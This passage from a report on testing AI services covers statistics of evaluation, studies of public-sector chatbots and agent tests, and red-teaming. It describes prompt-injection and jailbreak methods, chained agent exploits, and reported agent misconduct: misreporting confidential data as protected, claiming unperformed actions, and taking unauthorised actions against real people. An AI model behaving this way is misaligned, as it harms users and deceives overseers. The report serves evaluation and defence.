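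Princeton University, in a comment that draws on the same research, argues that failures like service B's are easier to deal with, because the shop can find the questions that always fail and fix them or pass them to staff. Until the shop has found those questions, though, service B may be worse for the customers it fails, because trying again never helps them. If the failing tenth come mostly from people who write in a second language, the service is also treating one group of customers badly, even if its average score is respectable. A report should therefore include the results for each kind of question alongside the overall score.

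### Margins of error

Even a well-made set of questions is a sample of what customers might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For n independent questions and a score of p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a margin of about 1.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%.

That calculation assumes that success on one question doesn't change the likelihood of success on another. Test questions often come in groups, such as ten about the same clause of the refund terms or ten variations on one original. If the agent misreads the clause, it will probably fail several of them. Statisticians measure this similarity with an intra-group correlation, which is 0 when results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 when the agent always gets a whole group right or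 a whole group wrong. For groups of m questions with correlation r, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.67, so the margin rises from 1.9 points to about 3.1, and the 1,000 questions give only as much precision as about 357 independent ones.

Repeating questions can add less information than writing new ones. Running 200 questions five times also gives 1,000 trials, and for service A, whose failures are random, these are as informative as 1,000 separate questions. For service B, each question gives the same result every time, so the repeats don't make the average more precise, and the margin is about 4.2 points, the same as for 200 questions asked once. A tester needs some repeats to find out which kind of service it is testing, but after that new questions are usually a better use of the money.

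The formula is inaccurate for scores close to 100%, where a good refund agent should be. An exact calculation for 998 successes in 1,000 requests gives a range from about 99.3% to just under 100%. The shop that had to follow its terms in at least 99.5% of cases therefore met the criterion on the tested requests, but the test did not rule out a true rate below 99.5%. It would have done so if the same two failures had occurred in about 1,450 requests. An auditor should state whether the criterion applies to the observed rate or to the low end of the range, because a shop can pass on the observed rate alone.

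NIST's report AI 800-3, from February 2026, describes more complex statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. NIST tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The margin of error covers only random variation. Many of the worst mistakes in testing have other causes, such as a faulty answer key or questions that customers would never ask, and these statistical models cannot correct them.

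### The reliability of agents

Agents need more measures than chatbots because they take many steps and their mistakes have direct effects. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and divided agent reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined twelve measures across these four categories and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on the 26 sound airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files.

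The team ran every task five times. It then reworded the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, renamed and rearranged the data the agents received, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, it asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A language model then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

Consistency was modest throughout. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. A shop that switches to a more capable model could therefore get better average performance but less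 consistent service.

The robustness score is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal rate, with a maximum of 1. Most models performed well when tools failed or data was rearranged. Many did worse when the team only reworded the request, although the newest models generally showed modest improvement. A test of a refund agent should therefore include "cancel my order" and "I don't want this any more" as separate requests.

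Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks will fail. The team therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination had generally improved in newer models on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. A shop that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff depends on discrimination, so it should measure this on its own requests.

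The most recent models did markedly better on safety, which this study defines as how often agents broke operating rules and how much harm would follow. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The researchers keep this score out of their overall figure so that good marks elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. But the safety score can itself hide them, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1% of them. A tester should therefore publish the number of violations at each level of severity.

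The study's main conclusion is that overall reliability, the average of the other three dimensions, improved only slightly over 24 months while success rates rose a good deal. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, and the researchers acknowledge that other designs could give different profiles. With only 26 airline tasks, a score of 90% could be off by roughly ten points or more, so small differences between two models mean little. The researchers also built the agents themselves, and a company's finished product, with its own checks and instructions, might be more or less reliable than any of them.

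*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds recoverability and governability to the scheme for services that act on other software or keep a memory. These concern, roughly, whether people can undo an agent's mistakes and keep control of it. Both seem relevant to refunds, since a shop can usually correct an underpayment the next day but may never recover money that went to a stranger.

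### Outcome, path and claim

After the runs, the network advises testers to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or odd runs, and to sort the faults into categories. Some will be faults in the test, such as a grader rejecting a correct sum because of its format. Some successful runs are also worth reading, because models have scored well without doing the task by searching for the answers online or finding them in files the tester left behind.

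To assess an agent, the tester compares the result of its work, the steps it took, and what it told the customer. Suppose a customer is owed a £40 refund. The tester uses the shop's payment records, not the conversation, to check whether £40 reached the right account, and uses the transcript to check whether the agent verified the customer's identity before paying. An agent that skips the identity check may pay the right person by luck, but skipping it will sooner or later cost the shop money. Another agent may follow every step, receive an error from the payment software, and still tell the customer that the refund is on its way. The tester can detect this only by comparing the agent's message with the payment records. It may be the worst of the three faults for the customer, because she has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

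How strictly testers should grade an agent's steps depends on the task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends checking the exact sequence of steps when the agent has a fixed procedure to follow. If the agent is free to choose its own method, the same check would penalize good solutions the tester hadn't thought of. It then makes more sense to check milestones, such as whether the right file contains the right information at the end, whichever tool the agent used. A refund agent probably needs both kinds of grading, because the identity check and the payment should happen in a fixed order but the conversation around them can vary.

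Testers can also give partial credit for the steps an agent completed, which helps developers see where it got stuck. Partial credit is less useful to the public, since a customer gains nothing if the agent completes four of five steps but doesn't make the payment. When a service performs badly, the Starter Kit recommends testing its components separately. If the agent reveals an address, for example, the shop needs to know whether the leak came from how the agent uses a tool or whether a filter on its replies should have caught it.

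### Thresholds

There is no universal pass mark, so the tester or the regulator has to choose a threshold. It is best to do this before seeing any results, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be set just below the service's score. According to the network's guidance, it is best practice to have the evaluation plan reviewed and approved in advance.

The Singapore institute recommends little or no tolerance for some failures. If a refund agent reveals one customer's details to another even once during testing, the shop has to fix the fault and retest until it is gone, however good the average result is. This is a sound way to respond to a failure, but it cannot guarantee that there will be none. A service that shows no such failure in 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. The retest also needs new questions of the same kind, because a shop could pass a repeat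 of the original question by blocking it.

When nobody can say what error rate is acceptable, the institute suggests comparing the service with an earlier version, with people who do the same job, or with similar services. For a refund agent, the error rate of the shop's own staff seems the fairest standard, if the shop measures it as carefully as the agent's. A comparison with last year's version shows only whether the agent has improved, and an agent that improves on a very poor version may still make too many errors.

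The difference between two scores has its own margin of error. If the old version scores 90% and the new one 92%, each on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the margin on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. Giving both versions the same questions usually narrows the margin, because neither can benefit from an easier set. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. A close comparison is therefore worth repeating with different questions before anyone acts on it.

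The right threshold also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Researchers at Princeton University argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who reviews its output but inadequate to act alone. A shop assistant who reviews each proposed refund can catch many of the errors if she has time to read each one properly. If the shop later lets the agent pay refunds without review, the test result is still valid, but the agent should have to meet a higher threshold.

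If a test only limits errors, an agent can pass by declining every request. Suppose one agent answers all of 1,000 valid requests and gets 900 right, while another declines 500 and gets 490 of the remaining 500 right. The second agent is more accurate on the requests it answered, at 98% against 90%, but it has helped 490 customers where the first helped 900. It has also made 10 mistakes instead of 100, which could make it the better choice if each mistake is expensive and the shop's staff deal promptly with everyone it turned away. A tester should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and declined requests separately, and should follow what happened to the customers the agent turned away.

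The test set needs some requests that an agent should refuse, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, with refusal as the reference answer. Refusals can also be hard to spot. An agent may never say no but keep asking for an order number that the customer has already given. A search of transcripts for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss this, and unless a person reads the conversation, the tester may record it as a customer who gave up.

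## What have tests of public AI services found?

People in Britain ask AI chatbots which benefits they can claim, when their tax is due and whether they need a visa. A wrong answer can cost them money, and they may never learn that it was wrong. Two British organisations have tested how well AI answers questions like these. The best model in one test scored 0.87 out of 1, and the service in the other gave accurate answers 90% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and only the second is for a service that the public uses.

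### Questions about government: CitizenQuery-UK

The Open Data Institute, a non-governmental, non-profit research organisation in London, led the first test. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the team copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the British government's website, and had a language model write questions about them with expected answers. The resulting set, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from childcare to immigration. Machine-written questions tend to be stiff, so the team modelled their style on real posts on online forums, mainly Reddit. Each question has an imaginary asker with a stated age group, education, income and part of the UK.

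The team put the questions to 11 models. A small program first set aside the replies in which a model declined to answer. A language model then split each remaining reply into single claims, and an AI judge compared every claim with the facts in the expected answer. Suppose the expected answer contains ten facts and a model makes twelve claims, and the judge finds support for nine of them. Precision is the share of claims with support, here 9/12 or 0.75. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1, here 9/10 or 0.9. The score for the reply is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.82 here.

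The table shows the results for five of the models when they received no example answers.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
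| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

For every model, the median is higher than the mean because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 is the clearest case. Based on the paper's reported spread, at least three-quarters of its answers must have scored above 0.85, while the worst quarter averaged less than half marks. Someone asking about her pension cannot tell which kind of answer she has received, so a model with a slightly lower median but fewer very bad answers could be safer for her.

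The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one good answer in 150, so most of the refusal rates in the table are too small to distinguish from its mistakes. Only Kimi K2 clearly declined more often than that. The Open Data Institute concludes that models should admit ignorance more often, because giving no advice about public services is better than giving bad advice. That is reasonable, but the test supports it only indirectly, because the team wrote every question from a page that contains the answer, so a perfect model would never have declined.

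The models' answers were also far longer than GOV.UK's. When the team showed the models three example answers to imitate, six of the 11 wrote shorter answers, but five of those six scored lower. Asking a chatbot to be brief may remove correct information as well as padding.

The scores seem too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the expected answer had facts. Half of its answers scored 0.923 or more, so the judge must have found support for at least 86% of the claims in them. If a typical expected answer had 15 facts, Claude's answer would have had about 32 claims, and the judge would have matched 27 of them to those 15 facts. Yet people who checked the lists of claims found few that overlapped. The judge was probably crediting statements that the expected answer didn't contain. Those statements may well be true, but nobody checked them against GOV.UK. Majithia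 and colleagues report that the judge agreed closely with people on a sample of outputs. They also acknowledge that the judge, a small version of Llama, was one of the 11 models tested and may have favoured its own answers.

The benchmark's largest limit is that it tests models rather than the apps people use. The model listed as ChatGPT 5.2 in the table ran without the instructions or web search in OpenAI's app. A chatbot that looks up the current GOV.UK page could do better than the model alone, or worse if it finds an outdated unofficial page. The answer key also goes out of date, because it reflects GOV.UK as it was when the team copied it. Three people checked the quality of a sample of 100 pairs, and only software has checked the remaining nearly 22,000.

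### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, a finished service on the same subject, searches the guidance on GOV.UK and has a language model write an answer from the passages it finds. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, built the service and describes a three-part evaluation in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In automated tests, software and an AI judge compare answers with reference answers each time the developers change something. In manual evaluation, content designers and subject experts from several departments read and grade conversations. Live monitoring tracks the service in use and sends doubtful answers to people for review.

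The developers judged every change by six criteria: whether answers keep to the passages the search found, address the question, get the facts right, include everything necessary, and avoid embarrassing the government, and whether the service performs consistently. An answer that keeps to the passages can still mislead if the search finds the wrong page, such as the sick pay page for employees when the user is self-employed. The developers therefore tested the search separately from the writing of answers.

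The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and reviewers scored 1,084 of the answers. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and reviewers examined the answers to 1,338 of them. Accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during development, which the developers attribute partly to their own changes and partly to better models.

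Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards that GOV.UK applies to its published pages. The remaining 10% of answers often covered only part of the question, so not all of them were false. An incomplete answer can still do harm, for example if it explains how to claim a benefit but leaves out the deadline.

GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. In the first pilot, it had sometimes given no answer because the user's wording was ambiguous, so the developers enabled it to ask what the user meant. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to questions that the service answered, about 79% of the questions within its scope got an accurate answer, roughly 9% got a flawed one and 12% got none. The flawed answers are more worrying than the missing ones, since a person who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

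The service's owner set the criteria, arranged the grading and published the results. Its experts and automated tools did the grading, and the post doesn't say how many of the grades behind the 90% figure came from each. The post also claims that GOV.UK Chat answers government questions better than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no figures for those assistants. The British AI Security Institute helped to attack the service before its launch, and users tried 508 times to get past its safeguards, but these attempts didn't measure whether ordinary answers were right.

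Owners can be frank about their own products, and this one published the service's refusals and its slow replies, which took 10.7 seconds on average. But some of its survey figures are imprecise. In the second pilot, 73% of respondents found the service useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 people whose answers the team analysed, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

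The Government Digital Service released the service in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch, and that performance matched the recent pilot. The most popular subjects were tax, driving and transport, and benefits. If accuracy was still 90% and the service answered 88% of the questions, more than 1,000 answers were inaccurate or incomplete in some respect.

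### Voting advice from consumer chatbots

In October 2025, about a week before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four well-known consumer chatbots. It compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters' opinions with parties' positions (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The four were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

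In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first recommendation was either the PVV, a far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance, regardless of what the user had asked. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority called the result a "highly distorted and polarised image" of Dutch politics.

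The 56% doesn't prove bias by itself, because perfect advice would produce a similar figure if half the imaginary voters in the test agreed with those two parties. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) also reports a more telling result, which no mix of voters can explain. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), hardly ever came up as a match, even for voters whose positions fitted theirs perfectly.

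The design works because the task is narrow and the two websites had already matched parties to voters by published methods, so the authority didn't have to make that judgment itself. Relying on the websites also limits the result. It shows that chatbots disagree with the websites, which themselves reduce politics to a list of statements. It doesn't show how many people changed their vote, and a result from October 2025 doesn't apply to the versions of these chatbots that people use a year later.

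Broadcasters can similarly compare an AI assistant's summary with their original article, although they also compete with the assistant for the same audience. In a 2025 study cited by Majithia and colleagues, the BBC examined how AI assistants represent its news.

### Agents in nine languages

In 2025 every member of the international network of institutes except the United States took part in the network's joint test of agents. The test was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The results therefore identify the models only by letter.

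*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of the exercise, which concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests with a trap, such as a list of messages to post, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, and people who knew each language marked the full record of what the agents did.

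The first agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, from about 33% in its worst language to 57% in its best. The second averaged 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. English did slightly better than the other languages overall, but only because of the first agent. With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

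Agents could fail a test without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to get the tools to work. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. The pass rate could also make an agent look safer than it was. In Farsi, both agents sometimes resisted planted instructions better than in English, but the Canadian testers who examined the transcripts suspected that the agents were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, including the attacker's. If so, the agents will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it, while a tester who looked only at the pass rate would expect them to become safer.

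France's testers concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is almost impossible to interpret. An agent passes if it refuses a request for a fake passport, but also if it completes a request to summarize a file. The team recommends separate rates for each kind of task and clear rules for borderline cases before marking starts. Testers had disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

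Two AI judges marked the same records as the human markers. The better judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for details, the human markers failed it because it had already started, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

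A second part of the exercise, led by the British institute, used hacking puzzles to study how the test set-up affects results. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) before the test cut it off, instead of 2.5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more. A search of the records found signs of missing files or similar problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The puzzles were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

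### Agents at ordinary work

The Singapore and Korean institutes then ran a test with no attackers. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming new employees, scheduling a meeting, booking a flight and handling a refund. Each job exposed the agent to sensitive information. For instance, the files for a new employee contained useful notes from the previous employee along with passwords and health details.

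The institutes agreed on the tasks and how to mark them, then each built its own test environment. An AI model played the user, and an AI judge marked each run against a list of 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. These covered correctness, such as whether the meeting was at the right time, and safety, such as whether a particular internal note reached an outside company. Every agent attempted each task ten times in each environment.

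No agent was fully correct and fully safe throughout. Adding up the published results shows that 29% of completed runs in Singapore's environment and 24% in Korea's met every criterion. Yet the agents met between 74% and 94% of the correctness criteria and at least 80% of the safety criteria, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. When a task has a dozen requirements, an agent can meet nearly all of them most of the time and still get something wrong in most runs. A single failure can still harm someone, for example if the agent includes their password in a welcome email.

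Agents often did the job well but leaked information. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent had no permission to reveal. In Singapore's environment, two of the three agents handled the delivery query correctly in all ten runs but never met all the safety criteria. The third met all the safety criteria in every run.

In the refund task, the shop's records marked the customer as a risk, and company policy was to send such cases to a supervisor without telling the customer why. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it must not reveal the risk flags. It then listed them in a message to the customer, and afterwards reported that it had kept them confidential. A tester who read only the agent's reasoning or its final report would have passed the agent.

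Agents also reported work they hadn't done. One told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached to an email that had no attachment. Another clicked a button to pay for flights, claimed to see a confirmation that never appeared, and entered the flights in the user's calendar. In several runs, agents guessed an email address instead of looking it up. If the guessed address belonged to a real company, a stranger would receive the employee's details.

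The comparison between the two environments may be the most useful result for other testers. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best agent met every criterion in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment and in 21 of 60 in Korea's. The model, tasks and criteria were the same, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Details of the environment, such as how the agent contacts the user, evidently affect the score, so one institute's score for an agent doesn't apply to another institute's set-up, let alone to a company's product.

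Baek and colleagues also tried to avoid rewarding agents for failure. An agent that never opens a confidential file cannot leak it, so the testers marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" when the agent hadn't reached the risky step, and reported how often this happened. One agent in Korea's environment received this mark on 19% of the criteria for one set of tasks. The AI judge did not always apply the rule. In one case, an agent read only the titles of some reports, and the judge praised it for protecting the contents.

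The simulated user also made errors. It sometimes invented facts, such as a confirmation number for a flight the agent had failed to book, and the agent then proceeded as if the booking were real. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user switched roles and offered to help the agent. Giving it more background information and stricter instructions reduced these errors. A testing body that uses simulated users should therefore read both sides of the conversation, or it may blame the agent for the simulated user's mistakes.

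People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's environment and 95.6% in Korea's. These rates are far higher than the one in the network's earlier test, although that rate counted whole tasks and so is not directly comparable. Agreement was probably higher because whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) leaves less room for interpretation than whether an agent behaved safely. In Singapore's sample, people still disagreed with the judge on at least one criterion in about one run in 12.

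### Live business services in Singapore

In both joint tests, the testers built the agents themselves. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, instead examined products that companies had built for actual use. The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, sets out the rules in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Each company had to submit an application that was live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it. The pilot matched 17 companies with 16 testing firms.

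Human experts were essential at every stage of testing these products, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. The AI judge's mistakes in the Singapore-Korea test illustrate why.

The AI Verify Foundation notes that almost all the applications tested were already in use, but mostly with a person checking the output. Customers may therefore see fewer mistakes than a test of the application alone would find.

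The pilot can't show how reliable business applications are in general, because companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most. The organisers were more interested in creating testing standards and a market for testing firms. According to the OECD, they replaced the pilot in July 2025 with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

### Comparing the designs

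| Test | Who did the testing | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CitizenQuery-UK | A research institute and its partners | How models compare on identical questions | What users of a chatbot with web search receive |
| GOV.UK Chat | The service's owner | How a finished service handles real questions | Whether an outsider would give the same marks |
| Dutch voting test | A data protection authority | Whether chatbots agree with established voting websites | Whether the advice changed anyone's vote |
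| Joint agent tests | Government institutes | Which faults agents commit, and how far results depend on the set-up | How often a particular company's agent commits them |
| Singapore pilot | Specialist firms | How to test live applications from outside | How reliable such applications are in general |

It is hard to get both real questions and ready-made answers. The Open Data Institute had an answer for each of its questions because it generated each question and its answer from the same page. The Government Digital Service had real questions, but people had to work out what a good answer to each would be, so reviewers scored only about 1,000 of the nearly 24,000 answers in its first pilot. Generated questions are better for comparing many models with little effort, while real ones are better for learning what the public asks and how a service handles badly worded questions.

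A testing body could combine them by taking a few hundred real questions from GOV.UK Chat's logs, removing personal details, and having benefits and tax specialists write the answers. It could then put the questions to GOV.UK Chat and the leading consumer assistants through their ordinary apps, and have outside experts mark the replies without knowing which service produced them. This would test the government's claim that its service beats the consumer assistants.

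Even that test would assess only the answer. GOV.UK Chat's surveys asked people whether they found it useful, and a person who receives a clear but wrong answer about her pension will probably say yes. To find out whether the service helps, someone would have to ask her again some months later, when she knows whether her claim succeeded.

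## How is security tested?

Security testers act like users who want a service to fail and who keep trying after it refuses, whereas most people who asked GOV.UK Chat about tax or benefits wanted it to work. Reliability testers can sample ordinary questions and calculate a margin of error, but attackers choose their questions deliberately and adapt each new one to how the last one failed.

### What testers try to make happen

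The best-known attack is the jailbreak, a request worded to make a model produce content that its developer or the service's owner has forbidden. A jailbreak might get a general chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or a shop's chatbot to insult a customer or reveal a discount code meant for staff.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI service reads, and the service follows it as if its owner had written it. The user is often the victim, as in the international network's joint test of agents. GOV.UK Chat answers only from published government guidance, so an attacker would first have to get text onto a government page. But if an agent reads a shop's incoming email, anyone who knows the address can send it hidden instructions.

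Testers also look for leaks of personal data. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official public record of the service, describes how the Government Digital Service tries to prevent them. The service leaves out whole documents that are likely to contain personal data. Software rejects any question containing something that looks like a phone number, an email address or a card number, and a language model checks each answer before the user sees it. Software can recognise a 16-digit number more easily than a name next to a diagnosis, so a tester would concentrate on personal data of the second kind. A tester should also check whether the filter blocks legitimate questions. For example, it would presumably reject a question from someone asking whether a phone number really belongs to the tax office.

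Finally, a service may act beyond its authority, like the refund agent that paid for an order nobody had placed. This can also happen without an attack, so testers have to give the agent ordinary work as well as hostile messages.

### A red-teaming exercise from start to finish

The testers and the provider first agree which parts of the service the testers may attack, which accounts and data they may use, what would make them stop, and who may see any dangerous output. To test a refund agent, they would use invented customers and a copy of the payment software. When AI agents do the attacking, technical barriers are also needed to enforce these rules. In July 2026, agents in one of the British AI Security Institute's own cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

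Testers next decide which kind of attacker to imitate, such as a bored customer with ten minutes, a fraudster with a week, or a specialist team with its own software. A finding that the service resisted attack means little unless the reader knows which kind they chose. Testers often know more than any real attacker would. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access makes government red teaming more effective. An outsider without such access would probably need longer than the testers did to find the same weakness.

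Testers can begin by asking directly for what they want, because services sometimes comply. If that fails, people try different approaches by hand, and programs then repeat and vary the attempts far faster than a person could. According to the New York Times profile, when a chatbot refused to give Xander Davies's team at the British institute dangerous biological information, the team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a detailed answer.

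Testers then grade the severity of each successful attack by how much harm it could do, how many people it could affect and how easily someone else could repeat it. They have to check that the harm is real. An agent that "reveals" an address it invented has made up information but leaked none. Testers should also consider flaws together. In 2025 the American centre found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user, that might each have received a low grade separately. CyberScoop reports that by combining them with a known hijacking technique, researchers could take over another user's agent in about half of their attempts.

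The testers report flaws privately to the provider, include a transcript so its engineers can reproduce the attack, and give it time to fix them. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Outsiders also need a way to report flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute welcomed schemes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who find ways past their safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Conventional software companies have long run such schemes.

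Fixes are harder to confirm in an AI service than in conventional software, because blocking one wording of an attack may leave many others that work. Testers therefore need to try new variations as well as the original attack. They also need to repeat attacks from earlier rounds, in case the fix has reopened an old weakness, and send some harmless requests to check that the service still helps ordinary customers.

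### Success rate and effort

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 12 of 400 planted emails make the refund agent pay out, the rate is 3%. Effort to first success is the time, money or number of attempts an attacker needs to carry out the first successful attack.

The success rate is the better measure when attacks arrive in bulk and each gets only one chance. A fraudster who sends the same email to 10,000 shops with that agent can expect about 300 payments. The rate is also useful for comparing two versions of a service against the same attacks, provided that the attacks don't favour either version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those older models are therefore expected to score lower. Half of the prompts came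 from an attacking model that wasn't used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's high score more convincing.

Effort matters more when an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reports that in its automated tests, the share of indirect prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed about 18 for an even chance of success before the improvement and about 330 after it. The increase may well deter a person who types each attempt, but it is a much smaller obstacle to a program unless the service detects the repeated failures and closes the account.

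OpenAI also combines the two in one measure. Its attacking models hold a conversation with Astra and adjust their approach as it answers. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A testing body could publish the same kind of result for a service, showing how the chance of at least one successful attack grows as the number of attempts rises from one to a thousand.

The effort needed to break a service's security depends heavily on who is trying, and the measurement ends when the testers give up. If two specialists find no weakness in 40 hours, the test shows only that the service withstood those two people for that long.

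### The 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat

Staff from across government tried to break GOV.UK Chat in the first, internal stages of the project, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Later internal testing produced jailbreaks, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), and the developers strengthened the filters before the first large public pilot. One layer of filters now checks the question and another checks the answer. The Government Digital Service reports that none of the 508 jailbreak attempts during the two public pilots succeeded.

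Attacks may still succeed occasionally even if all 508 attempts in a test fail. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the attacks the service will face, with the same chance p of success. The chance that all 508 fail is (1 − p)^508, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/508), or about 0.59%. On that assumption, the true rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.5%, which is compatible with the result, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 50 successes.

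Even in the pilots, the attempts were probably not independent. People who try to trick a chatbot usually try more than once, and many copy the same few tricks from the internet. If the 508 attempts amounted to only 50 different attacks, the upper limit would be about 5.8%.

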